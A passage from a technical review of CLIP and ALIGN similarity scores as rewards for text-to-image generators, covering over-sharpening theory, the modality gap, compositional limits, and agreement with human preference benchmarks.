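If the original generator ignores the prompt and produces images as often as they occur in the data, then original(x) = p(x), and the two cancel, leaving p(x | c), the exact distribution of images that go with the caption. In this idealised case, a score learned without any human ratings turns an unconditional generator into a perfect text-to-image generator. *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2025) describes contrastive training itself in these terms. In its account, the encoders reweight, or tilt, the product of the separate image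 and text distributions, which gives a distribution of images for each text and of texts for each image.

But current generators already follow their prompts. If the original generator samples from p(x | c), the same calculation gives p(x | c)² / p(x), which is proportional to p(x) p(c | x)² and so counts the caption twice. For other values of β, the exponent on p(c | x) is 1 + 1/β.

The table shows the effect on two images that are equally common in the data when the caption is three times as likely for the first as for the second. Each entry is the odds of producing the first image rather than the second.

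| Original generator | Before training | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 1 : 1 | 1.7 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 59,049 : 1 |
| Follows the prompt exactly | 3 : 1 | 5.2 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 177,147 : 1 |

The correct odds are 3 to 1. A generator that already has these odds becomes over-sharpened, producing more and more of the images that the caption fits best and dropping the rest. For "a red bicycle", it produces more catalogue photos and fewer Paris streets. This loss of variety can happen even if the reward has no errors.

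Some sharpening may be useful, because a real generator can follow its prompts too weakly. If it produces images in proportion to p(x) p(c | x)^0.5, training with β = 2 supplies exactly the missing half of the exponent. But no real generator fits this formula neatly, so the theory doesn't tell a developer which β to use. (With the plain cosine as the reward, each β has to be 100 times smaller for the same effect.)

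### How to read the numbers

CLIP's cosines between images and texts stay far below the theoretical maximum of 1. With ViT-B/32, Hessel and colleagues generally saw values from about 0 to 0.4 and never saw a negative one. Matched pairs typically score about 0.2 to 0.4, and LAION's threshold of 0.28 for keeping a pair falls within this range.

Hessel and colleagues rescaled the cosine to make it easier to read:

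CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

Multiplying the cosine by 2.5 stretches its usual range to roughly 0 to 1, though a cosine above 0.4 gives a CLIPScore above 1. The CLIPScore paper chose this factor for ViT-B/32 and warned that larger models might need another value. The rescaling doesn't change the ranking of positive scores. The paper's recommended version also puts "A photo depicts" in front of the text, which does change the cosine, so two people who report a CLIPScore for the same picture may have computed it differently.

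Small differences in cosine carry the information. Suppose two images have cosines of 0.31 and 0.30 with a prompt. Their CLIPScores are 0.775 and 0.75, which look almost equal. But the multiplier of 100 turns the gap in cosine into 1, and the softmax then gives odds of e to 1. If the prompt is the caption of one of the two images, an ideal score therefore gives the first image a probability of about 73% of being the match.

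The Bradley-Terry model also converts a gap of 1 into 73%, but that 73% is the share of people who would choose the first image. Contrastive training gives no reason for the two percentages to agree, so the image more likely to belong with a caption may not be the one most people would choose.

Comparisons across prompts are harder to interpret. The ratio p(c | x) / p(c) can't exceed 1 / p(c), so its maximum is lower for common captions than for rare ones. The natural log of the ratio can reach 6.9 for a caption that makes up one in 1,000 of all captions, and 13.8 for one in a million. Two images that match these captions perfectly would therefore have cosines that differ by 0.069. This makes a fixed threshold stricter on generic prompts, and gives developers who train on many prompts at once a reason to normalise the rewards within each prompt.

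### Why matched pairs don't reach 1

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They averaged the embeddings of 5,000 COCO photos, then separately averaged those of the captions, and found the two averages 0.82 apart in a space where every embedding has length 1.

"Mind the Gap" traces the gap between image and text embeddings partly to the untrained networks. Even with random weights, a deep network sends all its inputs into a narrow cone. One theorem shows that a wide random layer with ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, very probably makes two vectors more similar unless they are already very close. After many layers, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine between two images was 0.99. A second theorem shows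 that the cone's direction depends mostly on the random weights, so two encoders start out in different cones.

Training doesn't bring CLIP's image and text embeddings together. When Liang and colleagues shifted them towards each other, the loss rose, though at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered it. They also trained two small models from scratch at CLIP's final temperature. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one model, and from almost nothing (0.04) to 0.75 in the other.

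The cause of the gap remains disputed. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealised simulation in which the gap appeared even without the commonly proposed causes, such as image and text embeddings starting in different cones. It attributes the gap to contrastive training rather than to the difference between pictures and words. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further explanations, including insufficient training and captions that leave out much of what the image contains.

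When the cosine is used as a reward, the modality gap mainly explains the scale of the scores. Liang and colleagues report average cosines of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts. If these figures and the distance of 0.82 describe the same embeddings, the average cosine between an image and a random caption is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2, or about 0.15. A matched pair at 0.30 is then 0.15 above the average. After multiplying by CLIP's scale factor of 100 and exponentiating, that difference becomes a ratio of e^15, or about 3.3 million, so a score of 0.30 can indicate a very strong match.

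An offset shared by all images adds the same amount to every cosine with a given prompt, so it can't change which image scores highest. It's unclear whether removing the gap helps. Liang and colleagues obtained small gains in classification by widening it on some datasets and narrowing it on others. *Decipher the Modality Gap* mentions that two attempts to narrow it after training sometimes made performance worse.

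### Whether the cosine is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic doubt, that the cosine between two learned vectors can be arbitrary. They study linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item so that the dot product predicts what the user will like. In one common version, the developer can multiply the first entry of every item vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 3. This leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines between items. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but rescaling moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

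Since the training loss is the same for all these solutions, the cosine depends on which one the optimisation happens to reach. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, and suggest training on the cosine itself as a remedy.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the objection doesn't apply to models that, like CLIP, scale their embeddings to length 1 inside the loss, because stretching one dimension would then change the cosines that the loss depends on. Bouhsine's proof overlooks special arrangements of vectors that keep their length under a rescaling, but the embeddings of millions of varied captions are very unlikely to form one. The argument therefore holds for CLIP and ALIGN, and it shows that training gives their cosines a definite meaning, but not that this meaning matches what a user wants from a picture.

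### One space for attributes, positions and negation

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that even with perfect encoders, a cosine space that sorts images by basic content can't also represent which attribute belongs to which object, where things are, or negation.

The proof about attributes starts with a picture of two objects, such as a car and a ball. The picture's embedding should be close to those of a car and a ball and far from everything else. Kang and colleagues show that the best position by this standard is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled to length 1. They then assume that making a car red moves its embedding slightly in the direction of the word "red". A red car with a black ball becomes car + red + ball + black, and a black car with a red ball becomes car + black + ball + red. These sums are equal, so any caption gets the same cosine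 score with both pictures.

The argument about position uses three pictures of the same two objects. In the first, the objects are in the same part of the frame as in the second and in the same left-right order as in the third, so its embedding should lean towards both of theirs. But the captions that are true of the second picture are false of the third, and vice versa, so the best embeddings for those two lean in opposite directions. The first embedding therefore can't lean towards both.

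For negation, the argument implies that the embedding of "not a dog" is exactly opposite to that of "a dog". Kang and colleagues also require "not a dog" and "not a cat" to be more similar than "a dog" and "a cat", since most things are neither. Reversing both vectors doesn't change the cosine between them, so the negated pair can't be more similar than the original pair.

These proofs establish less than the claim. They require certain similarities to be larger than others, which many arrangements could satisfy, but they examine only the arrangement that is best by one particular formula. For attributes, a small change to that arrangement avoids the conclusion. If the red car with the black ball and its caption share a small extra component of 0.1 in a direction of their own, and the swapped scene and its caption share another, the correct caption beats the swapped one by about 0.01 in cosine.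 At a multiplier of 100, that means odds of 73 to 27. The broad categories stay where they were. Kang and colleagues tested their result with random noise added and found that the two scenes still had a cosine of approximately 1, but with so large a multiplier, a small departure from 1 could still be a usable difference.

Experiments on trained models also count against the proof about attributes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, froze CLIP and trained linear classifiers on its embeddings of CLEVR scenes, which show plain coloured shapes. Given a scene with two objects, the classifier had to name the colour of one of them. On combinations absent from its training, it was right 96% of the time from the image embedding and 100% from the text embedding, compared with 12% for guessing. It could not have been this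 accurate if scenes with their colours swapped had identical embeddings.

CLIP's own cosine was nevertheless higher for the correct caption than for the swapped one only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. Koishigarina and colleagues raised accuracy to 95% by multiplying the text embeddings by a single learned matrix, while still comparing one vector per image with one vector per text. Both the image and text embeddings already contained information about which colour belonged to which shape, but in directions that weren't aligned. On real photos paired with correct and swapped captions, the same method raised accuracy from 62% to 74% but made recognition of single objects slightly worse.

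The ideal score would separate these captions, because people write "red car" more often under pictures of red cars. Ordinary training does little to teach the encoders this distinction. If a swapped caption turns up in one batch in 1,000, a model that can't distinguish it from the true one incurs an extra loss of at most about log 2, or 0.69, in that batch, which averages to 0.0007 per image. Koishigarina and colleagues removed this problem by training their matrix with swapped captions in every batch.

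Kang and colleagues propose a more drastic fix. They compare up to 30 text tokens with each of an image's 197 patch vectors and pass the resulting grid of cosines to a small network that outputs the score. This raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on negation rose less, from 41.5% to 48.6%, and accuracy at naming flowers fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. They also trained a small scoring network on the single embeddings, but its accuracy on spatial relations stayed near chance. The case against a single pair of vectors is therefore weakest for attributes, since nobody has yet shown an equally simple fix for position or negation.

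### Long prompts

A perfect score would give full weight to every detail in a prompt, however long the prompt. If the details are independent, their log ratios add up, so leaving one out of the image would lower the score by the same amount whether the prompt has two details or twenty.

Because of CLIP's token limit, its score can at best equal the ideal score for the shortened prompt.

Newer encoders that accept longer texts still have to fit each text into one vector. In Kang and colleagues' simplified model, a text with k unrelated details is the sum of k perpendicular directions, scaled to length 1. An image that shows all but one of the details has a cosine of √((k − 1)/k) with the text. Omitting one detail therefore lowers the cosine by 0.29 when there are two details, 0.05 when there are ten and 0.025 when there are twenty. The penalty shrinks as the prompt grows, though ideally it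 would stay constant.

Crowded images show a similar dilution in practice. Kang and colleagues measured the cosine between COCO photos and the names of the objects in them, and found that it fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the names were about as close to pictures of random noise as to the photos.

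## How often the score agrees with human judgments

In theory, the CLIP score depends on what a picture shows and very little on how good it looks. Researchers have tested this by collecting human judgments of existing images or captions and counting how often the score ranks them in the same order as people do. These studies do not use the score to select or train anything. They find strong agreement on captions of photographs, modest agreement on images from the generators of 2022 and 2023, and agreement no better than chance on two collections from 2025.

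### Captions of photographs

CLIPScore began as a way to grade image captions. Older metrics compare a caption with several reference captions people wrote for the same photo, but CLIPScore needs only the photo.

The main test, Flickr8K-Expert, contains about 17,000 judgments in which people graded captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (free of errors). Hessel and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of caption pairs that the metric and the people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. CLIPScore reached 0.512, which would mean agreement on about 76% of pairs if there were no ties. The best earlier metric, which used reference captions, reached 0.501, and SPICE, a standard metric, reached 0.449.

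CLIPScore also beat the best older metric on two other collections. On Flickr8K-CF, where crowdworkers gave yes-or-no verdicts on 48,000 image-caption pairs, it scored 0.344 and the older metric 0.295. The 0.344 is not comparable with 0.512, because yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties and the study used a different version of τ for them. On Composite, a set of 12,000 ratings, CLIPScore scored 0.538 and the best older metric 0.524.

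How often CLIPScore agrees with people depends on how the two captions being compared differ. In the Pascal-50S dataset, 48 people judged each pair of captions for a photo, and Hessel and colleagues treated the majority's choice as the right answer. CLIPScore matched the majority 99.3% of the time when people had written both captions but one was wrong, 96.4% when a person had written one and a machine the other, and 70.4% when machines had written both. When people had written both captions and both were correct, it matched the majority 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Several metrics based on reference captions reached about 65% on these pairs, but they had an advantage because the judges saw a reference caption instead of the photo.

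Of these cases, choosing between two correct captions is the closest to ranking generated images with a reward. A good generator often produces several images that match the prompt, and people choose among them for other reasons.

CLIPScore also did well on ratings of alt text from Twitter and on captions of clip art. It did worse than the reference-based metrics on news captions, which often depend on names and background information that the photo does not show.

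For ALIGN, the direct evidence comes from Crisscrossed Captions, which adds human similarity ratings to the COCO photos and captions. Jia and colleagues ranked image-caption pairs by ALIGN's scores and by the human ratings, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.676 between the two rankings. The best earlier model reached 0.619.

Jia and colleagues fine-tuned ALIGN on COCO before measuring this result, so it is not zero-shot. The fine-tuning used captions and the usual contrastive loss but no human similarity ratings, so the agreement with people is still a by-product of matching images to texts. ALIGN and CLIP were tested on different datasets, and Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's on the same data, so the result does not show that ALIGN agrees with people more than CLIP does.

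ALIGN did less well at comparing images with each other, where its correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.772, below the 0.813 of an earlier dual encoder. Jia and colleagues suspect this is because ALIGN was trained only to compare images with texts. None of the studies of generated images below includes ALIGN, so its agreement with human choices between such images remains unknown.

### Generated images

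Grading several captions for one photo is the reverse of a reward's task, which is to compare several images for one prompt. An early test of that task came from Lee and colleagues, who trained a small network on about 23,000 of their good-or-bad labels for prompts such as "two green dogs on the table". The network receives CLIP's embeddings of image x and prompt c and outputs a reward r(x, c). The training loss has two parts:

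label loss: (y − r(x, c))², where y is 1 for a good match and 0 for a bad one

prompt loss: −log [ e^(r(x, c)/T) / Σ_j e^(r(x, c_j)/T) ]

The prompt loss applies only to good matches. It is CLIP's image-to-text loss, except that the incorrect prompts differ from the correct one only in details. The prompts c_j include the original prompt, such as "red dog", and altered versions, such as "blue dog" and "green dog". T is a temperature.

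The learned reward predicted the labellers' judgments more accurately than the CLIP score did. Both start from CLIP embeddings, so the embeddings must contain information about prompt match that their cosine similarity does not use. Koishigarina and colleagues concluded the same about information on which colour belongs to which object.

*DPOK* (2023) reports accuracy for prompts of the same kind. It collected good-or-bad labels for images from one pretrained model and used them to build comparison pairs. It also tested the CLIP score on the ImageReward test set, which has 6,399 pairs for 466 prompts from real users.

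| Prompts | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Location | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| Composition | 71.0% | 79.7% |
| Count | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| Users' own prompts | 54.8% | 65.1% |

The CLIP score was as accurate on location as ImageReward, a model trained on more than 100,000 human comparisons, but it was close to chance on users' own prompts. Part of the difference comes from how the pairs were made. A pair with one good and one bad label almost always contains an image with the wrong content, and CLIP's training prepares it to detect such errors. Users' prompts often contain many style words, and an annotator who ranks four to nine images for one prompt must often choose between images with nearly the same content.

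A bigger encoder helps only slightly. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that ViT-H/14, an open-source CLIP larger than any OpenAI released, matched human choices on 57.1% of the same ImageReward test set. On HPDv2, a newer collection of 798,000 choices, it matched 65.1%. For comparison, two human annotators agreed with each other on 65.3% of the ImageReward pairs and 78.1% of the HPDv2 pairs.

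*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) provides a third comparison with human judgments. After each choice, its web application replaced the rejected image with a new one. Users could also declare a tie, so the researchers adapted the accuracy measure. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer, half a point if only the prediction or only the answer is a tie, and no points otherwise.

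Chance under this rule is 56.8% rather than 50%, because a program that always answers "tie" gets half a point for every clear preference and a full point for every tie. A result of 56.8% would mean that 13.6% of the examples are ties. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-H/14 scored 60.8%, 4 points above chance. This lead is uncertain because the test set has 500 examples, which gives a sampling error of up to about 4 points either way.

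Human experts scored 68.0% at predicting users' choices, and PickScore, a version of the same CLIP trained on such choices, scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess someone else's choices. The prompt conveyed only part of the picture the user had in mind.

CLIP matches human choices much less often on the two newest collections. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) reports that the ViT-H/14 score matched the human choice 48.6% of the time on HPDv3, whose images come from 16 generators and from photographers. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025), CLIPScore matched the experts' choice on 51.0% of 1,000 pairs from recent generators, including Imagen 4, GPT-Image-1 and FLUX.

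*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) lists the same two figures for CLIPScore, so they probably come from the earlier papers rather than a new test. It also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that is given the prompt and both images, scored 76.6% on HPDv3 and 75.1% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Gemini's answers depend partly on which image comes first. Its accuracy on HPDv3 was 91.7% in one order and 61.5% in the other. CLIPScore can't have this bias because CLIP scores each image separately.

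The table collects the main results. The correlations are multiplied by 100.

| Test | Year of result | Measure | Chance | CLIP or ALIGN | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert, captions | 2021 | Kendall's τ | 0 | CLIP 51.2 | best older metric 50.1 |
| Flickr8K-CF, captions | 2021 | Kendall's τ | 0 | CLIP 34.4 | best older metric 29.5 |
| Crisscrossed Captions | 2021 | Spearman | 0 | ALIGN 67.6, after training on COCO | best earlier model 61.9 |
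| Good-or-bad pairs, colour | 2023 | accuracy, % | 50 | CLIP 82.5 | ImageReward 86.1 |
| Good-or-bad pairs, count | 2023 | accuracy, % | 50 | CLIP 66.1 | ImageReward 73.7 |
| ImageReward test set | 2023 | accuracy, % | 50 | CLIP 57.1 | two annotators 65.3 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 2023 | accuracy with ties, % | 56.8 | CLIP 60.8 | human experts 68.0 |
| HPDv2 | 2023 | accuracy, % | 50 | CLIP 65.1 | two annotators 78.1 |
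| HPDv3 | 2025 | accuracy, % | 50 | CLIP 48.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 2025 | accuracy, % | 50 | CLIP 51.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.1 |

Researchers also use average CLIP scores to rank whole generators, and these rankings also agree only weakly with people's. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by hand on 100 user prompts, and the ranking by average CLIP score had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with theirs. With only six generators, a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in eight. The CLIP score put Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, while people ranked it fourth. The top four generators' averages all lay between 0.268 and 0.276, so small shifts could reorder them. Stable Diffusion 1.4's ties to CLIP, through its text encoder and training data, may have raised its score, but one model is not enough evidence to tell.

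Ma and colleagues repeated the exercise with 11 generators and found a correlation of only 0.30. PickScore reached 0.81 in the same comparison.

### The same encoder with human choices added

PickScore and similar models keep CLIP's dual-encoder design, which computes the score as a product of two separate embeddings, but are also trained on human choices. Comparing them with CLIP is therefore close to a natural experiment, in which any gain in agreement with human judgments must come from what the encoders have learned.

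Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP ViT-H/14 and used its cosine similarity, times the learned multiplier, as the hidden score in the Bradley-Terry model. The training target is 1 if the user chose the first image, 0 if they chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the prediction, so a tie pulls the two scores together. Some users made many choices for one prompt, so each example counts less the more often its prompt occurs.

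The chosen and rejected images in a Pick-a-Pic example come from the same prompt, unlike the correct image and most of the wrong ones in a contrastive batch, so the subject alone rarely shows which image the person chose.

The extra training took under an hour on eight GPUs. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples, less than one pass over the 583,747 training examples. Nearly all the effort went into collecting the choices, which came from 4,375 users. Kirstain and colleagues also tried adding images from other prompts in the batch as wrong answers, as in CLIP's own training. This made the model less accurate at predicting preferences, which suggests that this task and matching images to prompts conflict to some extent.

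The Human Preference Score (HPS) applied the same idea to different people's choices. According to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), HPS's developers trained CLIP ViT-L/14 on choices from the Stable Diffusion community's Discord server. That dataset has 98,807 images for 25,205 prompts and is strongly biased towards certain styles. HPSv2 was trained instead on HPDv2, a dataset in which contract workers compared 434,000 images. The loss for HPSv2, like PickScore's, is a KL divergence between recorded and predicted preferences.

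Ma and colleagues tested these models on four collections and also trained a CLIP ViT-H/14 on their HPDv3 data. The last row comes from Hu and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test set | CLIP, untuned | HPS | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP trained on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 62.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
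| HPDv2 | 65.1 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| HPDv3 | 48.6 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 51.0 | – | 58.6 | 54.7 | – |

Training on human choices raised accuracy in every case, and the gains carry over to datasets a model did not train on. PickScore was trained only on Pick-a-Pic, yet it is 14.7 points more accurate than untuned CLIP on HPDv2 and 17.0 points more accurate on HPDv3. It must have learned something about taste that is not specific to the users of the web application where Pick-a-Pic was collected.

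A model's accuracy also depends on whose choices it was trained on. HPS, trained on the choices of enthusiasts on Discord, is more accurate than HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic, where the judges were also people making images for themselves. The amount of data can't explain this, because HPSv2 was trained on far more. On the ImageReward set, where the judges were paid annotators, HPSv2 is more accurate, and its training data also came from paid workers.

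On HPDv2, HPSv2 agrees with human choices 83.3% of the time, while two annotators agree with each other 78.1% of the time. This is possible because a model trained on many people's choices learns their average taste, while each annotator's choices also reflect personal quirks. The higher figure does not mean the model judges images better than people do.

The last row compares models of different sizes. The standard CLIPScore uses the small ViT-B/32, while PickScore starts from the larger ViT-H/14, so part of PickScore's 7.6-point lead may come from its size.

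Training CLIP on more human choices does not seem to improve its agreement with people much further on HPDv3. The CLIP that Ma and colleagues trained on HPDv3 reached 63.5% on its test set, slightly less than PickScore, which was not trained on that data. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that they trained on the same choices reached 76.9%. On this test set, training CLIP on human choices adds about 15 to 17 percentage points, and using a larger network that processes the prompt and image together adds another 11 or more.

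Some of the gain comes with a loss in prompt match. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that when PickScore and untuned CLIP disagreed, PickScore often gave the higher score to the more attractive image, which was at times less faithful to the prompt. This fits McAllister and colleagues' finding that training a generator with PickScore did little to improve prompt match.

### Why agreement falls to chance on recent images

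Disagreement among people limits how well any score can do, and this accounts for part of CLIP's weak result on the older collections. On the ImageReward set, two annotators agree 15.3 points more often than chance, and CLIP's accuracy is 7.1 points above chance, a little under half of that margin. CLIP's margin over chance is a little over half the human margin on HPDv2 and about a third of the human experts' margin on Pick-a-Pic.

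Disagreement among judges can't explain the newer results, however. In the main part of HPDv3, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2, yet CLIP did worse on HPDv3. For Multimodal RewardBench 2, three professional annotators rated each pair, and the researchers discarded pairs with wide disagreement or no clear preference. Annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the remaining text-to-image pairs.

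A better explanation for the HPDv3 results is that the dataset's images differ more in looks than in content. The evidence comes from LAION's aesthetic predictor, a small network that estimates from a CLIP image embedding how attractive people would find the picture. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, so if people chose images mainly by how well they matched the prompt, it should predict their choices poorly.

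| Test set | CLIP score | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic (chance 56.8%) | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| HPDv2 | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| HPDv3 | 48.6% | 59.9% |

On HPDv2 and HPDv3, an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt beats the CLIP score by more than 11 points. This shows that CLIP's image embedding contains usable information about looks, which the cosine similarity with the prompt largely misses. On Pick-a-Pic, however, the aesthetic predictor is no better than chance, so the balance between looks and content depends on how the images were collected.

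The images in HPDv3 differ especially widely in looks, ranging from the output of early generators to professional-looking photographs. Ma and colleagues chose these photographs by taking the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetic predictor, which probably gives such predictors some advantage on this dataset. However, the gap was similar on HPDv2, which has no such photographs.

People choosing images by looks alone would explain 50% agreement, but CLIP's agreement on HPDv3's test set was 48.6%. The set has 14,400 judgments, so sampling error would not normally produce a gap of 1.4 points. CLIP seems to give slightly higher scores, on average, to the images that people reject. Ba and colleagues (2025) found that images with richer content can score lower, which would explain the gap if people prefer such images. The theory also predicts lower scores for richer images, as in the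 example of the red bicycle on a wet Paris street.

CLIP's token limit and low image resolution can't explain why untuned CLIP scores at chance on HPDv3, because PickScore uses the same architecture and reaches 65.6% on the same test set. The token limit must still reduce accuracy somewhat when it cuts off a prompt. Part of HPDv3 uses prompts that vision-language models wrote as descriptions of photographs, and these tend to be longer than ordinary captions.

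Multimodal RewardBench 2 differs because the content of its prompts is also hard. Hu and colleagues took them from benchmarks that test lettering, composition and reasoning. A reasoning prompt may imply what the picture should contain without naming it, and learning to match captions gives an encoder little practice at making that inference.

The researchers also removed the easy pairs. They had nine vision-language models judge every pair twice, once in each order, and dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Many of the discarded pairs probably contained an obvious error such as a missing object, the kind of difference that CLIP detects best. The 51.0% figure therefore applies to hard choices between good images, and CLIPScore would presumably have done better on the full set.

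Two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 4B, also did poorly on the hard pairs, reaching only 50.4% and 51.7%. Both were on the panel that filtered the pairs, which may have lowered their results. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 3 points, so neither their results nor the contrastive score's result differs reliably from chance.

Hu and colleagues suggest that another reason models like PickScore do poorly is that they learned from images made by generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. Those images often had gross flaws, and learning to spot such flaws helps less when both images are nearly flawless. This would explain why PickScore beats chance by much less on Multimodal RewardBench 2 than on the older collections.

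### From agreement to selection and training

Under simple assumptions, an accuracy figure gives a forecast for best-of-n selection. Suppose that the score and the quality of images for one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

expected gain from best-of-n = ρ × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

A perfect judge choosing from 16 images would pick one that is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean. CLIP's 57.1% accuracy on the ImageReward set implies a correlation of 0.22 and a gain of 0.39 standard deviations. The true gain would be larger, because noise in the annotators' choices lowers the measured accuracy. If two annotators agree 65.3% of the time and their errors are independent, the correlation with real quality is about 0.33 and the gain about 0.57. An accuracy of 51.0%, without a correction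 for this noise, gives a gain of only 0.06.

A score that is wrong four times in ten can still be useful if generating images takes little compute. But these accuracies come from collections that mix images from different generators, while selecting the best image means comparing images from one generator. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators and 70.4% of pairs from one. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, was right on 71.0% and 59.1%. They give no such breakdown for CLIPScore.

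They also tested whether models that are more accurate on their benchmark are better at selecting outputs. Seven vision-language models each picked the best of eight outputs, and those with higher benchmark accuracy picked better ones, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task. This supports using agreement with human judgments as a guide to how well a model selects from a few outputs. However, CLIP was not among the seven, and picking one of eight images never leads far from what the generator normally produces.

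Training leads to images that score far higher than most of those in agreement studies, and the normal model's forecast can fail completely for them. The model assumes that score and quality stay related in the same way among the highest-scoring images. Agreement studies contain few such images, so an error can be too rare to affect accuracy and still dominate the result of training.

Suppose one image in 1,000 has a quirk that raises its reward by 1 without making it better. Such images appear in only about 0.2% of preference pairs, so errors on all of those pairs would lower the score's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A generator trained to the optimum of the reward objective with β = 0.1 would produce these images about 22,000 times as often relative to the others. If all other rewards were equal, these images would make up 96% of its output.

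## Tests that change one thing and watch the score

Controlled tests change one feature, such as the number of cups or a doctor's gender, and hold everything else fixed to check whether the CLIP score responds as it should. The score should fall if the caption gives the wrong number, but a doctor's race should make no difference if the prompt asks only for a doctor. These tests can show which features cause the score's mistakes, while agreement studies only show how often it ranks images as people do.

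In these tests, CLIP is good at detecting which things a picture contains but poor at detecting how they are arranged. Its score also changes with some features that should not matter. None of the tests includes ALIGN.

### Two captions for one picture

The simplest test scores the same picture with two captions, one correct and one with a wrong detail, so any effect of the picture's looks cancels out. Su and colleagues converted eight sets of test questions into this form, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on each.

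SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps something in captions of COCO photos. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs captions that contain the same words in a different order. WhatsUp and part of CV-Bench test where objects are, while CountBench and another part of CV-Bench test how many there are. The table gives accuracy in percent. HPSv3 is the 7-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained on human choices, starting from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

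| Test | Difference between the captions | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, add | an extra object or attribute | 89.9 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | a different object or attribute | 85.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 95.4 |
| CountBench | the number of objects | 82.6 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | attributes exchanged between objects | 71.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
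| CV-Bench, count | the number of objects | 57.8 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Winoground | the order of the words | 55.4 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| CV-Bench, relation | the position of objects | 53.5 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
| WhatsUp | the position of objects | 48.9 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Average | | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.3 | 76.5 | 89.4 |

CLIP is best at rejecting a wrong caption when that caption mentions something that isn't in the picture. Contrastive training exercises this skill. When both captions mention the same things and differ only in how those things are arranged, CLIP's accuracy falls towards chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 97.0% on WhatsUp, where CLIP is at chance, so the pictures themselves don't explain CLIP's low accuracy.

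CLIP did well on the "location" prompts in the DPOK study, even though it fails on positions. Those prompts ask for a setting, such as a dog on the moon, and CLIP can recognise the moon without working out where one object is relative to another.

The two counting tests give very different results, 82.6% on CountBench and 57.8% on CV-Bench, probably because their captions come from different sources. CountBench uses web images whose captions mention a number, which is the kind of text CLIP learned from. For CV-Bench, Su and colleagues turned questions about a scene into captions. A user's request for "four stop signs" may resemble either kind of caption, so neither figure reliably estimates how well CLIP would count objects in generated images.

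### What preference training costs

CLIP averages 68.2% on these tests, higher than PickScore and HPSv2, although both agree with people's choices more often than CLIP does. ImageReward averages 68.5%, about the same as CLIP. The CLIP model in this comparison may be the ViT-H/14 model from which PickScore was trained, since both have 57.1% accuracy on the ImageReward test set. If so, training PickScore on human choices lowered its accuracy on these tests by 4.4 points.

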